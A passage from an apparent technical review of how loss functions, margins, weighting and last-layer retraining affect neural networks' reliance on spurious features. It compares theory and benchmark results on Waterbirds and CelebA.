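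A margin-control loss should have little effect on which feature a network learns first, because SD, marg-log and cross-entropy all have a gradient weight of 0.5 at a margin of zero and differ only once some margins have grown. If learning order is the main cause of reliance on spurious features, networks trained with SD should also rely on the spurious feature at first and correct this later.

The optimiser may also affect which feature a network relies on. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat each training example as a player that can push the network towards the stable feature or the spurious one. An example gains more when its gradient aligns with the average gradient, so the more common strategy tends to spread. In their analysis, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the spurious feature, while the random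 variation of small batches favours the stable one. In their experiments on Coloured MNIST, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and random noise added to the images increased it.

The theory of Li and colleagues assumes squared loss, which has a finite target margin, so the reliance it predicts cannot come from a tendency towards ever larger margins. It also assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. In a linear model that can fit every example, batch size makes no difference, because training from zero reaches the same smallest-norm solution either way. Any effect of batch size must therefore come from how a network changes its features during training. If Li and colleagues are right, reliance on the spurious feature should vary with batch size even under a loss that targets uniform margins.

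### Group size and the neural tangent kernel

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) challenges the margin-based explanation most directly. It argues that networks rely on spurious features even when nothing pushes the margins up.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a linear network, it is proportional to the inner product of the two inputs. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another when trained with squared loss. The remaining error in each pattern shrinks like exp(−ηλt), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

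Lim and colleagues assume that the training data form clusters, each around its own mean. Majority examples form large clusters and minority examples form small ones. When the means have similar lengths, directions close to the means of the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns those directions first.

Their more important result concerns the network after training. Suppose the cluster means are perpendicular. If cluster k has share π_k of the data and a mean of length ℓ_k, the size of the linear network's weight in the direction of that mean is

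π_k ℓ_k / (σ² + π_k ℓ_k²),

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters. Take one cluster with 45% of the data and another with 5%, both with means of length 1. When σ² is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09. When σ² is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and with no variance they are equal. Large clusters therefore keep their advantage at the end of training only if examples vary within clusters.

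#### SD and squared loss

Lim and colleagues then ask whether SD removes this advantage. Adding SD to squared loss divides every weight by 1 + λ, so the decision boundary stays the same. With cross-entropy, SD moves the boundary. As λ grows, all outputs approach zero, where the slope of cross-entropy is −1/2 for every example. The ratios between the weights then approach those of squared loss, so the boundary approaches the squared-loss boundary, which still favours the large clusters. In an experiment with a two-layer ReLU network and four clusters in a plane, the two boundaries nearly coincided at λ = 1.

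One analysis concludes that the max-margin bias is not the only cause of reliance on spurious features. This seems right for the data it analyses, since squared loss does not reward margins above 1.

#### Whether the result conflicts with Theorem 2

Squared loss solves the linear task of Puli and colleagues. This is consistent with the result of Lim and colleagues because the two results rest on different assumptions about the stable feature. In the linear task, the stable feature equals the label exactly, and only the separate noise features vary within a group. Lim and colleagues assume equal variance in every direction, including that of the stable feature.

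Adding noise to the linear task shows how much this matters. Keep B = 10 and a minority of 10%, add independent Gaussian noise of variance v to both the spurious and the stable feature, and assume unlimited data. Squared loss then gives the weights (a calculation that is not in either paper)

w_z = 8v/D and w_y = (36 + v)/D, where D = (100 + v)(1 + v) − 64.

When v = 0, the spurious weight is zero, as Theorem 2 requires. The spurious feature overtakes the stable one once v exceeds 0.46. At v = 1, the spurious feature contributes 0.58 to a typical majority margin, while the stable feature contributes only 0.27. The classifier then labels about 13% of new minority examples correctly.

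0.46 is also the strength of weight decay, per training example, at which the spurious feature overtook the stable one in the noise-free task. The two values match because equal noise on all inputs affects squared loss in the same way as a penalty on the norm, and both put small features at a disadvantage.

So the results do not conflict. When the stable feature varies and examples outnumber features, no linear classifier can give every example the same margin, so Theorem 2 does not apply. Squared loss and SD still push margins toward a fixed value, but the actual margins spread around it. Lim and colleagues show that limiting margins is not enough, but they do not test a classifier whose margins are equal.

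The added noise also stops the stable feature from fully determining the label. At v = 0.46, the stable feature alone predicts the label correctly 93% of the time, so the spurious feature adds information and the ideal classifier uses it too. The usual explanation therefore accounts for only part of the reliance, because a classifier trained with squared loss relies on the spurious feature, relative to the stable one, about twice as much as the true probabilities justify.

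#### Evidence from ResNet-18

Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA with cross-entropy, squared loss and SD. They used a trained network's predictions to define a "shortcut label" for each dataset. The Waterbirds label marks only waterbirds on water as waterbirds, and the CelebA label marks only blond women as blond. Under all three losses, the networks' test predictions agreed slightly more often with the shortcut label than with the true label, at about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% against 95.1% on CelebA.

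The shortcut label differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land in one dataset and for blond men in the other. A network that agrees even slightly more with the shortcut label than with the true label must misclassify more than half of the group where they differ. Networks trained with SD were less than 50% accurate on both groups, whereas Puli and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of about 80% for SD on the same datasets.

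Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Lim and colleagues used one learning rate, one strength of weight decay and λ = 0.1, without separate settings for the two classes. Puli and colleagues tuned all of these except λ, and used worst-group accuracy to choose when to stop training. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of how well SD can do, but it strengthens the suspicion that tuning and per-class settings, more than the penalty itself, produced much of SD's benchmark score.

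The paper's direct evidence about the kernel is weaker. The shortcut label aligned better with the kernel than the true label did, but only by 0.015 to 0.026 on the two photographic datasets. For cross-entropy on Waterbirds, the variation between runs was three times the difference.

Pretraining had a clearer effect. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch classified photographs of dogs and cats by the animal's colour, which was the spurious feature, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, mostly classified them by species. The features a network starts with can therefore matter as much as group sizes.

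### Memorised minority examples

A network that relies on the spurious feature can still fit the minority training examples by memorising them. Once it has, the training loss no longer drives it to learn the stable feature. In the linear task, memorising a few examples needs a smaller norm than using the stable feature, so the memorisation and max-margin explanations agree there. But memorisation could also do harm under losses that do not maximise margins.

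A uniform-margin loss treats a minority example the same whether its margin comes from the stable feature or from memorised noise. If memorisation is the main cause of reliance on spurious features, such a loss should therefore fail whenever the network can easily fit noise. The two-layer network of Puli and colleagues is a partial counterexample. It could memorise the minority examples, yet the margin-control losses still succeeded, although the data had few noise features.

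#### A loss that adds a biased model's output

Fazla and Hashemi try to separate the two features by training two networks. The first is meant to learn only the spurious feature. After each epoch, every example gets the weight

exp(−loss / median loss),

so examples that the network already finds easy count most in the next epoch. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with five times that loss gets 0.007. Since the network learns the spurious feature first, this weighting favours the majority.

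The researchers then freeze the first network and train a second one with cross-entropy, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's outputs. With two classes, this changes the loss to

log(1 + exp(−(m + m_b))),

where m is the second network's margin and m_b is the frozen network's. If the frozen network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the majority and 0.05 on the minority, m_b is 2.94 for the majority and −2.94 for the minority.

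At the start of training, m is close to zero, and each majority example has a gradient weight of 0.05 and each minority example 0.95. The majority in Waterbirds is 19 times as large, so the two groups have equal total weight and their gradients on the background feature cancel. The loss therefore removes the background feature's early advantage.

For both groups to have the same loss, the second network's margin must be 5.9 larger on minority examples than on majority ones. A uniform-margin loss has the same aim but encourages the opposite, equal margins on all examples. The rationale is that the frozen network already accounts for the spurious feature, so the second network has to supply whatever is missing.

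In a linear model on separable data, this change does not affect the classifier that training converges to. For large margins the loss is approximately exp(−m_b) × exp(−m), which is cross-entropy with a fixed weight for each example. Fixed weights do not change the max-margin classifier. The added output can help only if training stops well before convergence, or if it causes a network to learn different features.

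Fazla and Hashemi use losses of this kind only to score examples, whereas earlier methods used them to train the final classifier. They add up each example's loss over the epochs in both networks, which takes less computation than measuring memorisation and gives separate difficulty scores for the spurious and the stable feature. They then select a subset of the data and train an ordinary network on it with cross-entropy. They report that training on 10% of the Waterbirds training set improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over standard training.

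The result suggests that cross-entropy can do reasonably well when the training set represents the groups better. It does not show that memorisation is the cause, because removing majority examples also changes the max-margin problem and reduces the background's advantage early in training.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

Changing a network's starting point would help distinguish whether it relies on a spurious feature because training favors large margins or because it learned that feature first. One could train the network on balanced groups until it relies on the stable feature, then continue with cross-entropy on the full, unbalanced data. If the max-margin bias is responsible, the network should come to rely on the spurious feature more and more as training continues. If the order of learning is responsible, the network should mostly keep relying on the stable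 feature. A linear model cannot distinguish these explanations for networks, because it converges to the max-margin classifier from any starting point.

Testing a network on backgrounds alone, as the researchers did with the coloured blanks, would show how a margin-control loss improves accuracy on Waterbirds. If uniform margins remove reliance on the background, the output should be nearly the same for water and land. If the starvation account is right, the outputs should still differ, but they should be less confident than after standard training. If the improvement comes from per-class settings, both outputs should shift towards the rarer class while the difference between them stays about the same.

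If a network has memorised its minority training examples, its margins should be smaller on new minority examples than on those. For example, a network with equal margins on all its training images might have much smaller margins on new photographs of waterbirds on land, but not on new photographs of waterbirds on water. That pattern would mean the loss had equalised the training margins by fitting individual images. Equal margins on new images from both groups would be strong evidence that the network had learned the stable feature.

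Lim and colleagues' explanation depends on variation within groups, which an experimenter can control in synthetic images. One could paste the same few birds, at a fixed size and position, onto many backgrounds, then repeat the experiment with birds that vary widely, keeping group sizes the same. If variation in the stable feature sustains reliance on the spurious one, squared loss and SD should remove that reliance in the first dataset but not in the second. If batch noise matters more, changing the batch size should have a larger effect than changing the birds.

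## Methods that give minority examples larger margins

A model trained with a uniform-margin loss can still use noise to raise its margins on minority training examples, which does not help it classify new minority examples. One remedy is to require larger margins on minority examples than on majority examples. Another is to keep the max-margin bias and change the training data so that the max-margin classifier relies less on the spurious feature.

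### Weighting the minority in cross-entropy

The simplest way to favour a small group is to multiply its loss by a constant, often chosen so that every group counts equally. On separable data, these importance weights do not change the direction a linear classifier converges to.

Two training examples show why. Suppose y x is (1, 0) for a majority example and (0, 1) for a minority example, so that each margin equals one of the classifier's two weights. Replace cross-entropy with exp(−margin), multiply the minority example's loss by c, and start from zero with very small steps. The majority margin then grows at the rate exp(−m₁) and the minority margin at the rate c exp(−m₂), which gives

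m₁ = log(1 + t) and m₂ = log(1 + ct).

Their difference levels off at log c while both grow without limit, so their ratio approaches 1 for every c. The table uses c = 10.

| Time | Majority margin | Minority margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 1.33 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 16.1 | 1.17 |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 29.9 | 1.08 |

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji et al., 2021) gives a shorter argument that covers whole-number weights. Giving an example a whole-number weight has the same effect as duplicating it, which leaves the max-margin problem unchanged. Wang and colleagues credit Xu, Ye and Ruan with the proof for other weights, and Byrd and Lipton with experiments in which importance weighting was ineffective for overparameterised networks.

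Weights still matter if training stops early, as the first row of the table suggests, or if no classifier fits all the data. Hill and colleagues' results on CelebA and CivilComments are consistent with the effect of weights fading during training. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply as training went on when they weighted groups equally, but not when they balanced the groups by removing examples. They did not test whether the max-margin bias caused the drop.

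### Losses with a polynomial tail

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of weights to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They propose losses that fall off as a power of the margin:

loss = 1/(m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β,

where α is positive and β marks the start of the tail. Below β, any loss works that keeps the whole function convex, smooth and decreasing.

In the two-example case with α = 1, the margins m₁ and m₂ eventually grow at rates close to 1/m₁² and c/m₂². The ratio m₂/m₁ therefore approaches the cube root of c, which is about 2.15 for c = 10. For other values of α, the ratio approaches c^(1/(α+2)), so a steeper tail (larger α) weakens the effect of the weights.

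Wang and colleagues prove the general version for linear classifiers on separable data. The direction converges to the unit-norm classifier that minimises

Σ c_i / (margin of example i)^α

among those with positive margins, where c_i is the weight of example i. The starting point and the choice of β have no effect on this limit.

Their main theorem concerns classes of unequal size, with no spurious feature. The classes form two clusters with perpendicular centres, and one has τ times as many training examples as the other. With α = 1 and a weight of about τ³ on the smaller class, the error on balanced test data goes to zero as the dimension grows, if the clusters are far enough apart. The max-margin classifier can have an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting. The weight matches the two-example case, where τ³ makes the minority margin τ times as large. The usual weight, τ, would be too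 small. The proof assumes a dimension of at least order n³ log n.

The experiments used 2% of the CelebA training set, in which the smallest of the four groups had 33 photographs. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 ten times per setting and tested it on equal numbers of photographs from each group. The table shows average test accuracy in per cent. "Trained to the end" means that training continued past the point where the network fitted every training photograph.

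| Loss | No weights | Usual weights | Squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, trained to the end | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Polynomial tail, trained to the end | 78.5 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| Cross-entropy, stopped early | – | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Polynomial tail, stopped early | – | 84.0 | 85.9 |

When training ran to the end, weights helped only the polynomial-tailed loss, as the theory predicts. But early stopping helped weighted cross-entropy more than it helped the polynomial-tailed loss, and the two losses then performed about equally well.

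In runs trained to the end, worst-group accuracy was 43.1% for cross-entropy and 53.3% for a tuned polynomial-tailed loss. A simpler method, cross-entropy on a subset of only about 130 photographs with groups of equal size, reached 72.1%, although with a standard error of 8.6 points.

### Scaling margins by group

A loss can also demand different margins directly. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, propose the vector-scaling (VS) loss. For an example in group g with margin m, it is

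ω_g log(1 + exp(ι_g − Δ_g m)).

Each group has a weight ω_g, a shift ι_g and a scale Δ_g. Setting every weight and scale to 1 and every shift to 0 gives cross-entropy.

Only the scale Δ_g affects the limit of training. For large margins, the loss is approximately ω_g exp(ι_g) exp(−Δ_g m), so the shift ι_g acts like another weight, and its effect fades as the weight's does. In the two-example case, a scale of Δ on the minority example alone gives it a margin of log(1 + Δ²t)/Δ. The ratio of the minority margin to the majority margin approaches 1/Δ, which is 2 when Δ = 1/2.

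Kini and colleagues prove that, for a linear model on separable data, the loss leads to the smallest-norm classifier with

margin ≥ 1/Δ_g on every example in group g.

A smaller scale therefore requires a larger margin, but it also gives minority examples less weight at the start of training, because an example's gradient weight is ω_gΔ_g/2 when its margin and shift are zero. Kini and colleagues use the shifts to counteract this.

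They tested the loss on Waterbirds, dividing each group's size by that of the largest group and raising the result to the power 0.3 to get the group's scale. Waterbirds on land then had a scale of about 0.29, so their target margin was 3.4 times that of landbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent after 300 epochs, averaged over ten runs. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), an earlier method from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss.

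| Loss | Alone | With group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Shifts only | 70.1 | 74.3 |
| Scales only | 75.4 | 79.9 |
| Shifts and scales (VS) | 76.7 | 78.9 |

Scales account for most of the gain, which is consistent with the theorem. However, the theorem assumes fixed features. According to *On the Implicit Geometry of Cross-Entropy Parameterizations for Label-Imbalanced Data* (2023), how these settings affect a network that learns its own features is an open question.

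#### A guarantee with a spurious feature

Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analysed an exponential version of the VS loss on data with a spurious feature. The stable part of an input has mean yμ_c. The spurious part has mean aμ_s, where a equals y in the majority and −y in the minority. Every coordinate also has Gaussian noise with variance 1. Let R be the total signal strength, ‖μ_c‖² + ‖μ_s‖². Their main conditions are that

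- the stable signal is at least as strong as the spurious one
- the dimension d is at least a large constant times both n² log n and nR
- each group's scale is within a factor of two of its share of the training data, with weights and shifts set to match.

For gradient descent started from zero, the worst-group error is then at most Q(cR/√d), where c is a constant and Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. The bound does not depend on how small the minority is.

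Behnia and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error when every scale is 1. If the two signals are equally strong and the imbalance is severe enough, the error stays above a positive constant as d grows, whatever the weights and shifts, while the error under the VS loss goes to zero. Their numerical example of this gap sets n = d^(1/8) and makes the majority d^(5/16) times as large as the minority, which leaves less than one minority example. The gap does exist for weaker signals, such as R = d^0.55, where the required imbalance is possible.

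In this regime every example is a support vector, so each margin equals 1/Δ_g. When Δ_g is the same for every group, the max-margin classifier is also the smallest-norm uniform-margin classifier, as described earlier. The lower bound therefore applies to linear models trained from zero initialization with a uniform-margin loss. A uniform-margin loss with a target of 1/Δ_g for each group, instead of a single target, would reach the same classifier as the VS loss.

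### When the max-margin classifier is best for the worst group

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explained when removing majority examples helps the worst group. They used extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in a sample, and found that whether removal helps depends on the tails of the data distribution, meaning how often values far from the average occur.

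A one-feature example, not taken from the paper, shows the connection. Suppose two classes have centres equally far from zero on opposite sides, and one class has 100 times as many examples. A boundary at zero is equally far from both centres, but the max-margin boundary lies halfway between the closest pair of examples from opposite classes. The larger class's example in this pair is usually farther from its class centre, which shifts the boundary towards the smaller class.

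With Gaussian features of variance 1, the most extreme of 10,000 examples lies about 3.85 from its centre on average, and the most extreme of 100 lies about 2.51 away. The boundary shifts by half the difference, or 0.67. With 100 million and 1 million examples, the shift is only about 0.42, and it goes to zero as both classes grow. With exponential tails, the shift stays at about 2.3 on average, and with heavier, power-law tails, it grows. Cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one removes the average shift in every case.

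According to Hill and colleagues' summary of the result, the max-margin classifier converges to the classifier with the best worst-group accuracy as the number of examples goes to infinity, under certain conditions on the tails. In the analysis, the dimension stays fixed and the class means move apart as the dataset grows. The result does not conflict with the theorem of Puli and colleagues, because that theorem requires enough noise features to memorise the minority, and a fixed number of features cannot memorise a minority that keeps growing.

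### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining changes the training data only for the last layer. Researchers train a network in the standard way, then freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer on held-out data. The method assumes that the network has learned the stable feature but gives the spurious one too much weight in its output. In the original version, deep feature reweighting, the held-out set has the same number of examples from each group.

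The retrained layer is a linear classifier, so the convergence theorem for cross-entropy applies to it. But in the tests by Hill and colleagues mentioned earlier, the layer had not reached the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The correlation between a group's smallest margin and its test accuracy was below 0.3 on Waterbirds, around 0.5 on CelebA and near zero on CivilComments.

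Experiments on group balance varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining a layer on the held-out set clearly beat standard training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. Retraining a layer at a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that balance from the start.

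Hill and colleagues give the same explanation for the success of methods that don't use group annotations. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the first network's probability for the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 gets 37 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. Minority examples tend to have low p, so the weighting partly balances the groups.

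#### How large the weights should be

Weights can work in last-layer retraining because the held-out examples often outnumber the features and no linear classifier fits them all. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for two Gaussian classes of unequal size, trained with squared loss. Let π be the smaller class's share of the data, r the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the smaller class that equalises the two error rates is

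r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ).

The usual weight, r, is the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. It is correct only when examples vastly outnumber features or the classes are equal in size. If the smaller class has 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, r is 4 but the formula gives 7. The formula's weight also minimises the error of the worse class, provided that raising the weight always lowers the smaller class's error and raises the larger's, as it did in the simulations.

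The formula requires δ < 2π, which means the number of features must be less than twice the number of examples in the smaller class. With more features than that, no weight is large enough to equalise the errors.

Removing examples from the larger class also equalises the classes, but it wastes data. In the case above, with class means a distance of 2 from the origin, Stromberg and colleagues' formulas give an error of 5.5% with the best weight and 9.1% with removal. They also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA, and the best weight again rose as the number of retraining examples fell.

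Squared loss has a target margin of 1, so this analysis concerns a weighted uniform-margin loss. The weights affect the learned classifier because noise prevents equal margins when there are more examples than features. If a linear model could give every example a margin of exactly 1, training from zero would reach the same classifier with any positive weights.

### Comparison with uniform-margin losses

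Uniform-margin losses need the least information. Group-sensitive losses, and polynomial-tailed losses with group weights, need group annotations for every training example, while deep feature reweighting needs them only for the held-out set. Setting a different margin for each class requires only class labels. For example, *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives larger margins to classes whose features have a larger average squared size, which includes their spread around the class mean. But a margin set by class is the same for blond men and blond women, and the per-class versions of the uniform-margin losses also treat these two groups alike.

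When the model is overparameterised, unequal margins have the stronger guarantee. The idealised linear model used earlier (500 examples, 50 of them in the minority, and d = 1,000) shows how much they can achieve. This calculation, which is not in any of the papers, sets the minority margin to a chosen multiple of the majority margin.

| Training | Stable weight w_y | Spurious contribution B w_z | Minority test accuracy | Majority test accuracy |
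|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal margins | 0.15 | 0.68 | 7% | 99% |
| Minority margin 5.2 times as large | 0.47 | 0 | 66% | 66% |
| Minority margin 9 times as large | 0.76 | −0.61 | 78% | 53% |
| Equal margins, 50 examples per group | 0.09 | 0 | 62% | 62% |

A ratio of 5.2 stops the classifier from using the spurious feature, and so does cutting the majority to 50 examples. Neither gives good accuracy, because the classifier still fits most of each training margin with noise. The stable feature alone would classify every new example correctly. A ratio of 9, which matches the group sizes, makes the classifier use the spurious feature in reverse. The ratio at which the classifier stops using the feature rises to 8.3 at d = 10,000 and approaches 9 as d grows, which agrees with the scales that Behnia and colleagues chose for very high dimensions.

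When there are fewer features than examples, uniform margins work better than unequal ones. In the linear task, they recover the stable feature exactly. Unequal margins cannot do this because a classifier that uses only the stable feature gives both groups the same margin, so it cannot exactly meet targets that are larger for the minority.

The benchmark results do not show which approach is better. On Waterbirds, the VS loss gained 8.6 points over cross-entropy and SD gained 9.7, but the experiments differed. Kini and colleagues averaged ten runs and did not tune the exponent, but they used group annotations in training. Puli and colleagues averaged two runs and used annotations only on the validation set, to choose among 96 combinations of settings. The CelebA results are even harder to compare because Wang and colleagues used only 2% of the training photographs.

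None of these experiments compares the two approaches directly. Kini et al. and Wang et al. tested their losses against cross-entropy, group DRO and other losses designed for unbalanced data, but not against SD or squared loss. Puli et al. did not test group-sensitive losses. A direct test could compare SD with a single target margin for all groups and SD with a separate target for each group, using the same network, tuning budget and annotated validation set.
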